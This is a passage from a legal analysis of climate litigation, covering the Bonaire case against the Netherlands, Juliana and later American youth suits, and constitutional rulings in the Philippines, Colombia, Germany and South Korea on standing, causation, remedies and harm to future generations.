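The Urgenda order covered emissions up to 2020. A second collective action concerned later targets and protection against warming that had already begun. Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island of about 26,000 people, sued the state for failing to protect the islanders from climate change and for treating them worse than people in the European Netherlands.

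On 25 September 2024 the district court in The Hague allowed Greenpeace to sue under Article 3:305a but not the eight residents. According to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. The Netherlands*, the court reasoned that Greenpeace's claim already covered the residents' interests, and that they had not shown that climate change affected them personally and directly in a way that justified separate claims. The first reason would exclude even a badly injured resident whose claim added nothing to Greenpeace's. The second resembles the requirement of personal harm in other legal systems, but here it disadvantaged the islanders little because Greenpeace could continue on their behalf.

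The Hague District Court ruled for Greenpeace on 28 January 2026. Its English summary of the judgment, *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, describes both present and future harm. Average temperatures had already reached harmful levels, and residents had increasingly felt the effects of climate change for years. By 2050 the sea would rise by 14 to 34 centimetres if global emissions were low, and 16 to 37 if they were high. Greenpeace therefore represented a much smaller and more exposed group than Urgenda had, even though the court had refused to hear claims from individual members of that group.

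The judges found that the state had violated Article 8, the ban on discrimination in Article 14, and a similar ban in a protocol to the Convention. They assessed Dutch policy as a whole, using the framework the Strasbourg court set out in the Swiss women's case. They found that the Netherlands had no binding emissions target for 2030 and had less than a 5% chance of reaching its non-binding one, a cut of 55% from 1990 levels. The state had known for three decades that Bonaire was especially vulnerable, yet it took concrete steps towards a coherent adaptation plan only after a recommendation in 2023.

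Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls the ruling unique for its finding of discrimination. The court saw no good reason for the state to plan later and less systematically for the people whom climate change would hit sooner and harder, though it did not require identical measures on a tropical island and in the European Netherlands. The judges could therefore measure the state's treatment of Bonaire against what it had already done for its other residents, as well as against climate science.

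The Hague District Court ordered the state to write binding emission targets for the whole economy into national legislation within eighteen months, with interim targets up to 2050. The state must also disclose how much the country may still emit and draw up an adaptation plan for Bonaire that it can carry out by 2030. The law firm Wijn & Stael's *ESG litigation under the WAMCA* notes that the legislator may decide how to achieve the targets. Even so, the order comes closer than the Urgenda order to the limit the Supreme Court set in 2019, because it requires legislation and specifies part of its content.

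The government announced an appeal on 10 April 2026. In a letter to parliament, *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (Dutch government, 2026), the climate minister questioned the court's legal framework and the obligations it had derived from decisions at UN climate conferences. The minister also objected to including international aviation and shipping, which specialised UN agencies regulate. The order took effect despite the appeal, so the government asked the appeal court to suspend the part about emission targets. Quell (2026), in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*, reported that the broadcaster NOS concluded in July, after an investigation, that the government was not taking measures to meet its obligations to Bonaire.

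On 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal refused most of the state's request to pause the Bonaire ruling. The state must still set its targets by 28 July 2027, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, but it may leave out international aviation and shipping. Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reports that the court allowed this because Greenpeace had made no demand about those emissions, so the district court should not have included them in its order.

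The appeal was still pending on 4 December, when ministers informed parliament about how it would proceed in the Dutch government's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026). The government's objection to the use of conference decisions also bears on the method the Supreme Court used to reach 25%. The appeal judges may therefore have to decide how far that method extends when the targets are for 2030 and beyond and the government no longer agrees that the figures bind it.

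## Juliana and the American youth cases: harmed claimants whom the court said it could not help, 2015 to 2026

In August 2015, two months after Urgenda's first victory in The Hague, twenty-one young Americans asked a federal court in Oregon for a much larger order than Urgenda had won. Their case, *Juliana v. United States*, lasted almost ten years and never reached trial. In 2020 the appeal judges accepted that climate change was already harming some of the plaintiffs, but dismissed the suit because they thought no federal court had the power to grant the remedy.

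### A right to a stable climate, and a national plan

The plaintiffs were between 8 and 19 years old when they sued. Their lawyers came mainly from Our Children's Trust, a non-profit firm that brings climate suits against governments on behalf of young people. The environmental group Earth Guardians also joined the case, as did the climate scientist James Hansen, as guardian for "future generations".

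The plaintiffs relied chiefly on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges have read this clause as protecting some rights that the Constitution does not mention, such as the right to marry. The plaintiffs argued that it also protects a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They added a claim that the atmosphere falls under the public trust doctrine, an old rule that governments hold certain natural resources, such as navigable waters, on behalf of the public and must not let them be ruined. They did not accuse the government of breaking a statute.

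Most of the complaint was about things the government had done. The government had leased 107 tracts of land for coal and approved leases for 95,000 oil and gas wells. A federal bank had put $14.8 billion into petroleum projects overseas, and the tax code rewarded drilling. Officials had known the risks since at least 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's administration warned that burning fossil fuels could change the climate and raise sea levels.

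The plaintiffs asked for a declaration that all this violated the Constitution. They also wanted an injunction ordering the government to stop supporting fossil fuels and to prepare a national plan to phase out emissions and draw down the excess carbon dioxide in the air. A judge would have to approve the plan. Their experts put the safe level of carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, and by 2020 the actual level was above 410.

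The trial judge, Ann Aiken, let the case go ahead in 2016. She defined the right as freedom from catastrophic climate change, meaning change that would kill people, shorten lives, cause widespread property damage, threaten food supplies and dramatically alter the planet's ecosystem. The government tried repeatedly to stop the case before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to halt it in 2018 but called the breadth of the claims "striking". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, invited Aiken to let the government appeal early, and she reluctantly agreed.

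### Water scarcity and floods: the injuries the judges accepted

In 2020 the Ninth Circuit decided *Juliana v. United States* by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Hurwitz wrote for himself and Judge Mary Murguia. Because there had been no trial, they viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, who had to show only a genuine dispute about the facts on which their standing depended.

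All three judges agreed that the plaintiffs had met the first part of the federal test, injury in fact. Jaime B. said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home, separating her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Levi D. had evacuated his coastal home several times because of flooding. The majority found evidence that climate change was affecting at least some plaintiffs "now in concrete ways". The government objected that climate change affects everyone, so an injury from it is not particular to anyone. Hurwitz answered with Justice Kennedy's point from *Lujan* that the number of people injured does not matter. One injured plaintiff was enough, so the judges did not have to decide whether Hansen could sue for people not yet born.

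The judges also found enough evidence of causation. The United States had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and was still producing about 15%. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had accepted a share of 6% as enough. About a quarter of the fossil fuel extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where drilling and mining require the government's permission.

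An earlier Ninth Circuit decision had found the causal link too weak in a case about local agencies' failure to regulate five oil refineries, whose effect on the climate was too small for scientists to detect. The *Juliana* plaintiffs avoided that problem by challenging more than fifty years of federal policy together. A trial could still have shown that these policies were not a substantial factor in the flooding of one boy's house, but the plaintiffs had presented enough evidence of causation to take that question to trial.

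The case therefore did not fail for want of a present, identifiable victim.

### Why two judges thought they could not help

To establish redressability, the plaintiffs had to show both that the relief they wanted was substantially likely to reduce their injuries and that a court had the power to grant it.

On the first part, the judges thought a declaration alone might comfort the plaintiffs but would not protect anyone's home. An order to end federal support for fossil fuels would help more, but the plaintiffs' own experts had testified that it would fall far short of what was needed. One called for "nearly complete decarbonization", and others for reforestation, better public transport and hydrogen-powered aircraft. Many of the emissions behind the warming were decades old or came from other countries. The experts' evidence of how great the danger was supported the claim of injury, but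 it also made any order against a single government look inadequate.

The plaintiffs replied that partial relief had been enough in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Hurwitz answered that Massachusetts had the advantages of being a state and holding a procedural right. The majority was "skeptical" that the *Juliana* plaintiffs could meet the normal standard without those advantages, but did not decide the point.

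The majority decided the case on the second part, holding that designing or supervising a plan to decarbonise the country was beyond a federal court's power because it would involve choices about transport, energy and public spending that belong to elected politicians. The plaintiffs argued that the court could order a plan and let the government choose its contents. The Dutch courts had accepted much the same argument from Urgenda. Hurwitz and Murguia rejected it because a judge would later have to decide whether the plan was good enough and then supervise the government for many decades.

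The majority relied on *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), where the Supreme Court refused to rule on electoral districts drawn for party advantage because it found no manageable standard for deciding when politicians had gone too far. The 350 parts per million that the plaintiffs' experts proposed did not solve this problem, because it describes the whole world's atmosphere and the judges could not see how an order to one government would achieve it. The Dutch percentage applied to one country's emissions, so anyone could check compliance against a national inventory. A similar American figure would have answered part of the majority's objection, though probably not its doubt that judges should choose the figure.

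Hurwitz called the plaintiffs' evidence compelling, wrote that the government's policies might hasten an "environmental apocalypse", and "reluctantly" told the plaintiffs to take their case to politicians and voters.

In dissent, Judge Staton described the plaintiffs' right as a right to the country's survival. Judge Hurwitz, writing for the majority, doubted that anyone would have standing to enforce such a right, since all citizens would feel the end of the Republic equally and no one's injury would be particular. The remark was not necessary to the decision, and it is in tension with his own statement that the number of people injured does not matter. A person whose city is destroyed by the sea also loses a home, which is a particular injury. But a future defendant could quote the remark against plaintiffs who fear a disaster that would harm everyone at once and cannot show a smaller injury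 they have already suffered.

### Judge Staton's dissent

Josephine Staton, a trial judge sitting temporarily on the appeals court, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approached. In a footnote, she corrected the comparison by adding that the government had also sped up the asteroid.

Staton began with the constitutional right, writing that the Constitution "does not condone the Nation's willful destruction". She called this the perpetuity principle and compared it to the right to vote, which the Supreme Court treats as fundamental partly because other rights depend on it. Every liberty, she reasoned, likewise depends on the survival of the organised society that protects it. The Constitution does not state the principle, but neither does it expressly give courts the power to strike down laws. Staton found support in the Preamble's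 promise to secure liberty for "our Posterity", in the president's oath, and in Abraham Lincoln's argument during the secession crisis that no government provides for its own end.

She limited the principle to threats to the country's existence that were approaching a point of no return and that the government had helped cause. She thought no earlier case had met those conditions. The principle would not entitle anyone to clean air or let judges choose the best level of pollution.

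This definition of the right changed what counted as a remedy. Staton regarded today's floods and droughts, which a court could do little about, as the first signs of a much larger injury, the crossing of an irreversible threshold. An order that only delayed the crossing would therefore give the plaintiffs real relief, and each tonne of emissions would matter more as the threshold came closer. She read *Massachusetts v. EPA* as having already settled that a perceptible slowing of climate change is enough. The state's procedural right in that case had excused it only from proving that EPA would regulate if ordered to reconsider, and had no bearing on whether lower emissions would help.

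Staton also denied that the case lacked a standard for judges to apply. She thought scientists could establish at trial, as a question of fact, what amount of emissions would irreparably devastate the country. Courts had also supervised large reforms before. They spent decades desegregating schools, district by district, after *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and in 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an order that overhauled California's prisons. If the plaintiffs had asked for too much, the trial judge could grant them less.

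Finally, she argued that delay would make the harm irreversible. The country could still correct a racial injustice in *Brown*, 91 years after the Emancipation Proclamation, but no later vote could restore the ice sheets.

The majority replied that Staton had offered no measure of how much climate change amounts to destroying the Republic, or how much delay amounts to relief. The lack of a measure is the weakest part of her dissent. She called 350 parts per million a "clear line", but the atmosphere had passed it decades earlier, so a judge could not use it to decide when the government's conduct had become unlawful or when an order had achieved its purpose. Her forecasts of more than eight feet of sea level rise by 2100 also came from the most extreme scenario in a government report. Her stronger point is that the plaintiffs wanted a trial, and the majority ruled out every possible remedy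 before hearing what the evidence would support.

### A smaller request and a final dismissal

In February 2021, the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Juliana v. United States* before a larger panel. The plaintiffs then asked Judge Aiken for permission to amend their complaint. They dropped their request for the national plan and asked mainly for a declaration that the country's fossil fuel energy system was unconstitutional. Aiken allowed the change in June 2023, and in December she again refused to dismiss the case.

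The amendment removed the request that had troubled the majority most, but the 2020 decision had also held that a declaration alone would not relieve the injuries. On 1 May 2024, a new Ninth Circuit panel granted the government a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order to a lower court, and directed Aiken to dismiss the case without another chance to amend. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the plaintiffs' appeal on 24 March 2025. Such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution protects a stable climate.

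### Held v. Montana: the same lawyers in a state court

Our Children's Trust had meanwhile won a case in Montana. Sixteen young people sued the state in 2020, again describing present injuries, including harm from heat, wildfire smoke and drought. Montana's constitution, unlike the federal one, expressly guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", so judges did not have to infer an environmental right from a general clause about liberty. State courts also apply their own rules on standing because Article III does not bind them.

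The Montana plaintiffs also asked for a remedial plan at first, but Judge Kathy Seeley struck out that request in 2021 as beyond her power. They were left with a challenge to a state law. According to Drugmand (2026), in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*, the law barred regulators from considering climate impacts when they reviewed fossil fuel projects. A judge could remedy that violation by striking down the law.

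The case went to trial in June 2023, and the plaintiffs and their experts testified about the harm climate change was already doing in Montana. Seeley ruled for them that August. The Montana Supreme Court upheld her decision in December 2024 by six votes to one and held that the right to a clean environment includes a stable climate system. The state had argued that Montana's emissions were too small to affect the global climate, but the court held, as the Dutch courts had, that this did not excuse it.

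The *Held* ruling removed a ban on considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. It did not limit emissions or require officials to refuse a permit after considering them. That modest result helps to explain the victory. The larger differences from *Juliana* were the text of Montana's constitution and a remedy that a judge could carry out in a single order. Judges in both cases accepted evidence of present injury, although *Held* is sometimes presented as proof that such evidence wins climate cases.

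### Eighteen children against the discount rate

The next federal case challenged a method of calculation. In December 2023 eighteen Californian children sued EPA and other federal bodies in *Genesis B. v. EPA*. When an agency compares the costs and benefits of a rule, it usually discounts future amounts to reflect the idea that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar later. The formula is:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

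At the 2% discount rate that government guidance recommended from 2023, $100 of climate damage avoided fifty years from now counts as about $37 today. The children argued that discounting made strict climate rules look less worthwhile, led EPA to allow more pollution, and discriminated against the people who would be alive to suffer from it.

The trial judge dismissed the suit in May 2024 because the children asked for a declaration, which *Juliana* had held insufficient. He gave them "one more chance", according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Genesis B. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, and they added a request for an injunction against discounting. He dismissed the case again in February 2025.

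The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *G.B. v. USEPA* (2026) on 9 April. The judges found no injury from discrimination because the discounting guidance favours present consumption by children as well as adults. The economist Joseph Stiglitz had told the court that discounting harms children and future generations most. The judges replied that an unequal effect does not violate the Constitution without an intention to discriminate. They also found no legal authority for treating children and future generations as a single group.

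The children had a second set of injuries, including homes lost to wildfire and illness from smoke. The government conceded for the appeal that at least one of them had a sufficient injury from climate change, so the judges went on to causation. The children's causation argument depended on a chain of events. EPA would have to consider a new greenhouse gas rule, discount its benefits and rely on the result. It would then have to adopt a weaker rule than it otherwise would, the extra emissions would have to worsen the climate, and that change would have to harm these children. The judges cited *Clapper* and called the first three links speculative.

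They thought the first especially doubtful because President Donald Trump's administration had told EPA to consider greenhouse gases as little as the law allowed. By this reasoning, the less a government intends to regulate emissions, the harder it is to challenge the way it weighs them. The reasoning is sound for a suit about future rules, but it pushes claimants towards challenging particular decisions after officials have made them.

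### Three executive orders and hundreds of decisions

In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, twenty-two children and young adults challenged three executive orders that Trump signed in 2025 to increase coal, oil and gas production. ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) lists their arguments: the orders violated their rights to life and liberty, exposed them to a danger the government itself had created, and exceeded the president's powers, partly by suppressing climate science.

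The *Lighthiser* plaintiffs got further with their evidence than the *Juliana* plaintiffs had. Judge Dana Christensen heard two days of testimony in Montana in September 2025. According to *Lighthiser v. Trump*, by the plaintiffs' co-counsel Public Justice, he found that climate change presented a children's health emergency and that the challenged orders contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries. But he dismissed the case on 15 October for lack of standing.

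The appeal judges were less favourable on causation. In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), issued on 2 June, the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether the plaintiffs were injured. It held that the link between the orders and the alleged injuries was too speculative, because agencies act for many reasons and might have approved the same mines and pipelines under other laws. For the same reason, blocking the orders might not prevent the emissions.

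The plaintiffs had tried to learn from *Juliana* by asking only for an order forbidding the government to carry out the president's instructions, rather than for a plan. But that order would have covered hundreds of present and future actions, from staff cuts and cancelled research grants to the wording of government websites. For each new decision on energy, a judge would have had to work out whether officials were following the president's instructions or acting for some other reason. Christensen had said that he and the parties would be holding hearings for the rest of their lives, and the appeal judges agreed.

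The full court refused a rehearing on 10 August. Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders* that no judge had asked for a vote on it.

### Whether anyone should bring these suits

Some environmental lawyers have long worried that cases like *Juliana*, which combine an ambitious claim and a sympathetic story with a weak remedy, could give sceptical judges an occasion to tighten standing rules for everyone, including groups with more modest suits. At worst, the Supreme Court could have taken the case and cut back *Massachusetts v. EPA*. On the day of the 2020 decision, a law professor writing on *Reason* magazine's legal blog called the defeat "almost certainly foreordained", given what the justices had already signalled.

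Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit's Juliana Decision*, were more hopeful. They pointed out that the majority had accepted injury and causation, which later plaintiffs could build on. The majority dismissed the case on redressability, and Hayes and Peltz argued that if it had instead called climate change a political question, no constitutional climate claim could have succeeded in the Ninth Circuit again.

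The later cases give more support to the critics. The 2020 ruling on declarations helped defeat the *Juliana* plaintiffs in 2024, and then the plaintiffs in *Genesis B.* and *Lighthiser*. The *Genesis B.* opinion is also binding precedent, and any defendant in the western states can cite its strict account of causation.

Youth plaintiffs also lost ground, less visibly, on procedure. In 2020 the government argued that the *Juliana* plaintiffs must challenge agency decisions one at a time under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies. The judges rejected this because the claim was about the combined effect of many decisions. Six years later the *Lighthiser* judges criticised the plaintiffs for trying to get round such procedures and described the case-by-case approach as normal. Their decision does not set a precedent, but it weakens one of the few points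 that the *Juliana* plaintiffs had won outright.

The feared Supreme Court ruling did not come, and the dispute has moved away from injury. In *Genesis B.* the government conceded injury for at least one child. Hayes and Peltz were right that *Juliana*'s finding of injury would last, but plaintiffs have not yet won a federal case with it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers answer that the courts have not rejected the rights they claim. Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) stresses that the *Lighthiser* judges did not rule on the legality of the orders or on the injuries, and that courts routinely review executive orders without taking over the policy behind them. The firm also objects that suing over one agency decision at a time takes years, while the harm to its clients grows. Delay harms these plaintiffs in a way it would not in most constitutional disputes,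 because the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air. They therefore have good reason to sue early, but the urgency does not justify choosing a claim so broad that a judge will dismiss it.

The federal cases make it hard for young plaintiffs to show both causation and a workable remedy. *Juliana* satisfied the judges on causation because it challenged half a century of policy, but that breadth made the remedy unmanageable. A suit over one small decision would be easy to remedy, but the decision might have no detectable effect on the climate, as with the five refineries. The best target is therefore a single decision that leads to very large emissions.

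On 16 November 2026 twenty-one petitioners represented by Our Children's Trust challenged EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule that limited carbon emissions from existing coal plants and new gas plants. They are aged 1 to 27, and sixteen of them were in the earlier *Lighthiser* case. Drugmand reports that, according to their lawyers, the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California's energy use produces. The D.C. Circuit is not bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings, and if it finds the repeal unlawful, the court can set it aside without supervising energy policy. But in 2009 the D.C. Circuit turned away climate claimants who could say only that serious effects "may" occur at some point, so the petitioners will again have to begin with the harm they have already suffered.

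## Constitutional courts that counted future harm: the Philippines, Colombia, Germany and South Korea, 1993 to 2024

The American youth plaintiffs had to begin with floods, smoke and drought they had already lived through, but courts in the Philippines, Colombia, Germany and South Korea have accepted cases about harm that lay mostly decades ahead. A court can do this either by recognising future people as claimants and letting someone alive today sue for them, or by treating the future harm as a present interference with the rights of living people, who then sue for themselves.

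### Filipino children who sued for the unborn

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, their parents and an environmental organisation sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to make him cancel every timber licence in the country and issue no new ones. They alleged that the Philippines had had about 16 million hectares of rainforest twenty-five years earlier and no more than 1.2 million in 1987. They also alleged that, at the current rate of logging, the forests would be gone by the end of the decade.

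The children said they represented their own generation and "generations yet unborn". A trial judge dismissed the suit in 1991. He thought they had not identified a specific legal right, that logging policy was a political question, and that cancelling the licences would unlawfully impair contracts.

The Philippine Supreme Court reversed the trial judge in July 1993. Davide (1993), in *Oposa vs. Factoran*, wrote for the court that the children could sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations". He relied on the 1987 constitution, which requires the state to protect the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". He took this to mean that present and future generations should have fair access to natural resources, so each generation has a duty to preserve them for the next. By asserting their own right, the children were also performing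 that duty. Because this reasoning rests on an obligation of living people, it avoids some of the philosophical doubts about whether people who do not yet exist can have rights.

The court probably did not need the passage about the unborn to let the children sue. The government had not disputed that they could bring a class suit. They were also living citizens with a constitutional right of their own, and their complaint alleged that their parents' generation was already suffering from damage that included water shortages, erosion and drought. Dante Gatmaytan, a Philippine law professor, argued in 2003 that the passage had no practical effect and that the case was a Pyrrhic victory.

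The judgment only revived the lawsuit, a narrower result than its reputation suggests. The justices assumed the facts alleged in the complaint were true and said the children would have to add the licence holders as defendants before a court could cancel any licence. The plaintiffs never took the suit to a final judgment.

Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed only with the result. He noted that the "class" seemed to include everyone living in the country, now or in the future, and that his colleagues had not said whether such a broad group could sue in all circumstances. He also thought the right to a healthful ecology was too general for a defendant to know what he was accused of. In 2014 another justice, Marvic Leonen, urged the court to abandon or narrow the *Oposa* rule. He argued that a living claimant cannot know what unborn people would want, and that a defeat might bind them to a judgment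 they had no part in.

The court had by then adopted its 2010 procedural rules for environmental cases, which allow any Filipino citizen to sue on behalf of others, including generations not yet born. A Philippine claimant therefore no longer has to rely on the 1993 passage, whatever its legal weight.

### How 25 young Colombians made a forecast personal

In *Future Generations v. Ministry of the Environment*, 25 people aged 7 to 25 sued the Colombian government in 2018 over deforestation in the Amazon. They used the *tutela*, a fast procedure by which anyone can ask a judge for immediate protection of fundamental rights. A court in Bogotá rejected the *tutela* that February because it thought the claimants should have used the popular action, a separate procedure for protecting interests that the public shares.

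The claimants connected official climate scenarios to their own lives. With an average life expectancy of 78 years, they expected to spend their adult lives between 2041 and 2070 and to be old after 2071. Under those scenarios, Colombia would be 1.6°C warmer in the first period and 2.14°C warmer in the second.

Colombia's Supreme Court ruled for the claimants on 5 April 2018. *STC4360-2018* (Tolosa Villabona, 2018) set strict conditions for using a *tutela* to protect a shared interest. The claimant must be directly affected, the violation must be proven or threatened and not merely hypothetical, and the court's order must mainly restore individual rights. As written, these conditions require about as direct a personal stake as those of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The judges held that the claimants met them because life, health and access to water all depend on the ecosystem.

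The judgment is less clear about whom the claimants represented. The judges said that the children were defending their own rights and not representing anyone else, but later counted them among the "future generations" that warming would directly affect. They also wrote that environmental rights extend to the unborn and limit what living people may do, so the unborn were part of the reason for the ruling even though they were not claimants.

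The court added an unusual rights-holder by declaring the Colombian Amazon itself a "subject of rights", as the country's Constitutional Court had done for the Atrato River in 2016. It then ordered:

- the presidency and two ministries to produce a plan against deforestation within four months;
- the same bodies to draw up an "intergenerational pact" within five months, with the claimants' participation and measures to reduce deforestation to zero;
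- every municipality in the Colombian Amazon to update its land-use plan within five months;
- three regional environmental authorities to prepare their own action plans within the same period.

The judges said that deforestation in the Amazon had risen by 44%, from 56,952 hectares in 2015 to 70,074 in 2016, but those figures give an increase of 23%. Elsewhere, the judgment gives 44% as the increase for the whole country. The mistake does not undermine the case, since the government had promised to reach zero net deforestation in the Amazon by 2020 and was moving away from that goal.

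The government did not reach that goal. A year after the ruling, the claimants told the court in Bogotá that the authorities had not complied with its orders. Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Colombia Supreme Court Case*, put forest loss in the Colombian Amazon at 138,000 hectares in 2018, nearly twice the 2016 figure, although they describe it as a decrease from 2017. By 2025 the loss had fallen to 77,805 hectares, according to Reuters' *Colombia’s 2025 forest loss hits two-decade low, government says* (2026). That was still 11% more than in 2016, the year that prompted the lawsuit.

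These figures don't measure how much forest the judgment saved. Land grabbers and others had moved into areas the FARC guerrillas left after the peace agreement, so deforestation might have been worse without the orders. But the case shows how little a court achieves by setting short deadlines for dozens of public bodies in a region the state only partly controls.

### A German law that would use up the carbon budget

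Germany's Climate Protection Act of 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits for each sector of the economy until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025. The climate activist Luisa Neubauer and other young people complained to the constitutional court that the law did too little. Two environmental associations and people in Bangladesh and Nepal also filed complaints.

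In March 2021 the judges found part of the law unconstitutional. The order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany (2021) depends on an argument about freedom over time:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which includes reaching climate neutrality. Parliament had given this duty a measurable goal by adopting the temperature limits of the Paris Agreement.
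2. Those limits leave the country a finite carbon budget.
3. Almost every activity, from heating a home to visiting relatives, still causes emissions. The constitution protects people's freedom to do these things.
4. A tonne emitted today is unavailable later. As the budget runs out, the duty to protect the climate will carry more weight against other interests, and the state will be entitled, and eventually obliged, to impose restrictions that would be excessive now.
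5. A law that allows generous emissions today therefore already affects the later freedom of people now alive. The state must justify it now, because nobody can put the carbon back into the budget once the restrictions arrive.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a country has 7,000 million tonnes left to emit and currently emits 700 million tonnes a year. If it cuts emissions by 35 million tonnes every year, it reaches zero after twenty years and uses exactly its budget:

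½ × 700 × 20 = 7,000

Now suppose it cuts by only 20 million tonnes a year for the first ten years. Its emissions fall to 500 million tonnes a year, and over the decade it uses:

(700 + 500) ÷ 2 × 10 = 6,000

That leaves 1,000 million tonnes. To stay within the budget while cutting at a steady rate, the country must reach zero in four years, since ½ × 500 × 4 = 1,000. The yearly cut rises from 20 million tonnes to 125 million. Someone who was 15 at the start would be 25 when the steep cuts began and would have until the age of 29 to give up fossil fuels.

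A government advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its share to keep warming to 1.75°C. Germany's Constitutional Court found that the emissions allowed by the country's climate law would use up most of this by 2030. An essay on Verfassungsblog compares this to driving at full speed towards a point where the car must stop, so that the driver has to brake harder the later they start.

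The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect". German lawyers normally speak of an interference with a right when the state restricts somebody, for example by banning an activity. The climate law did the opposite for most people by permitting emissions. Minnerop writes in *The 'Advance Interference-Like Effect' of Climate Targets* that the decision "revolutionised" the traditional concept of interference.

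### Who could use the argument, and who could not

The judges accepted complainants who were personally affected, even if millions of others were affected just as badly. They rejected the two associations, which wanted to sue as advocates for nature. In the Bonaire case, by contrast, the Dutch court turned away the islanders and admitted Greenpeace.

The court held that the state has an objective duty to protect future generations, which binds the state without giving anyone a corresponding right to sue. It reasoned that people not yet born do not yet hold fundamental rights. The young complainants could still benefit from the constitution's environmental clause, which mentions future generations, because a law that restricts a living person's freedom must comply with the rest of the constitution.

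The more obvious complaint, that climate change would injure people and damage their property, failed. *Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights* explains that the judges considered it because they thought it plausible that the rights to health and property were affected. But they find a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate, and they did not think either was true of Germany.

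The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal faced some of the worst physical dangers, but the argument about freedom could not help them because future German restrictions would not apply to them. The successful claim protected people from the burden of a sudden move away from fossil fuels, and only indirectly from floods and heat.

The argument also assumes that a future German government will obey the constitution. If it ignored the carbon budget, the drastic restrictions would never come, and people would suffer more warming. The essay on Verfassungsblog acknowledges this by calling the later restrictions "normatively" inevitable, meaning that the law will require them whether or not politicians comply. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, also finds weaknesses in the court's concept of freedom over time, though she treats the decision as groundbreaking.

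The remedy was limited. The judges objected to the lack of a sufficient plan for the years after 2030 and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to supply one. They accepted that estimates of the national carbon budget were uncertain and left the 55% target for 2030 in place. Within months, parliament went further than the order required. It raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

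In January 2022 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints that several German states had inadequate climate laws. The complainants could not identify an emissions budget for any one state, so the judges could not say that its current laws were using up anyone's future freedom. Opponents of a nuclear plant would face the same obstacle, because the risk of a reactor accident can rise or fall but is not a fixed quantity that one decade uses up at the expense of the next.

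### South Korea's missing targets

Nineteen young activists filed South Korea's first constitutional climate complaint in March 2020. Three more complaints followed, and the Constitutional Court heard all four together, with about 255 claimants. The claimants in one complaint, filed in June 2022 for 62 young children, included a fetus of about twenty weeks nicknamed "Woodpecker". The child had been born by the time of the judgment, and dozens of living children had made the same complaint, so the result did not depend on whether an unborn claimant could sue.

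South Korean law required greenhouse gas emissions to fall at least 35% below 2018 levels by 2030, a target the government had raised to 40% by decree, and required carbon neutrality by 2050. It set no targets for 2031 to 2049. On 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court unanimously held that this gap violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment and gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to change the law.

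In South Korea, the claimants lost their challenge to the 2030 target. Five of the nine justices thought the government's yearly targets up to 2030 were unconstitutional, but the court needs six votes to rule that way.

The South Korean court, like the German court in *Neubauer*, left the 2030 target in place and objected to what the law left out for the years after it. The German judges treated the law as an interference with freedom, while the South Korean justices held that the state had failed in its positive obligation to protect people. They asked whether the law shifted an excessive burden to the future, and noted that the people who will bear the worst of climate change have little say in today's elections. The South Korean argument is simpler because a claimant can point to the coming physical harm as well as the coming restrictions, and does not have to show that a law permitting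 emissions takes away anyone's liberty.

*통시적 자유보장과 사법적 파상력*, a Korean-language comparison of the two rulings, objects that the South Korean court still thinks mainly in terms of human dignity and individual liberty. It calls for a much larger change in legal theory, away from placing humans at the centre. The Colombian declaration that the Amazon has rights goes further in that direction, but the deforestation figures give little reason to think that such rights make a forest safer.

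### Which approach has spread

Lawyers and judges around the world cite *Oposa*, but few courts have let anyone sue on behalf of people not yet born. The Colombian judges said the children were suing for themselves. The German court denied that future people hold rights, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled only for current residents, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether James Hansen could represent future generations. The young plaintiffs in *Held v. Montana* won with evidence of injuries they had already suffered.

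Arguments that treat future harm as a present wrong against living people have had more influence on outcomes. The Colombian claimants relied on their life expectancies, the Germans on a carbon budget, and the South Koreans on nineteen years for which no emissions targets had been set. The strict German version, in which permissive laws interfere with future freedom, has spread less than the general idea that a government wrongs young people now by leaving most emissions cuts until later. Judges can adopt that idea without new rules on standing because the claimant is a living person.

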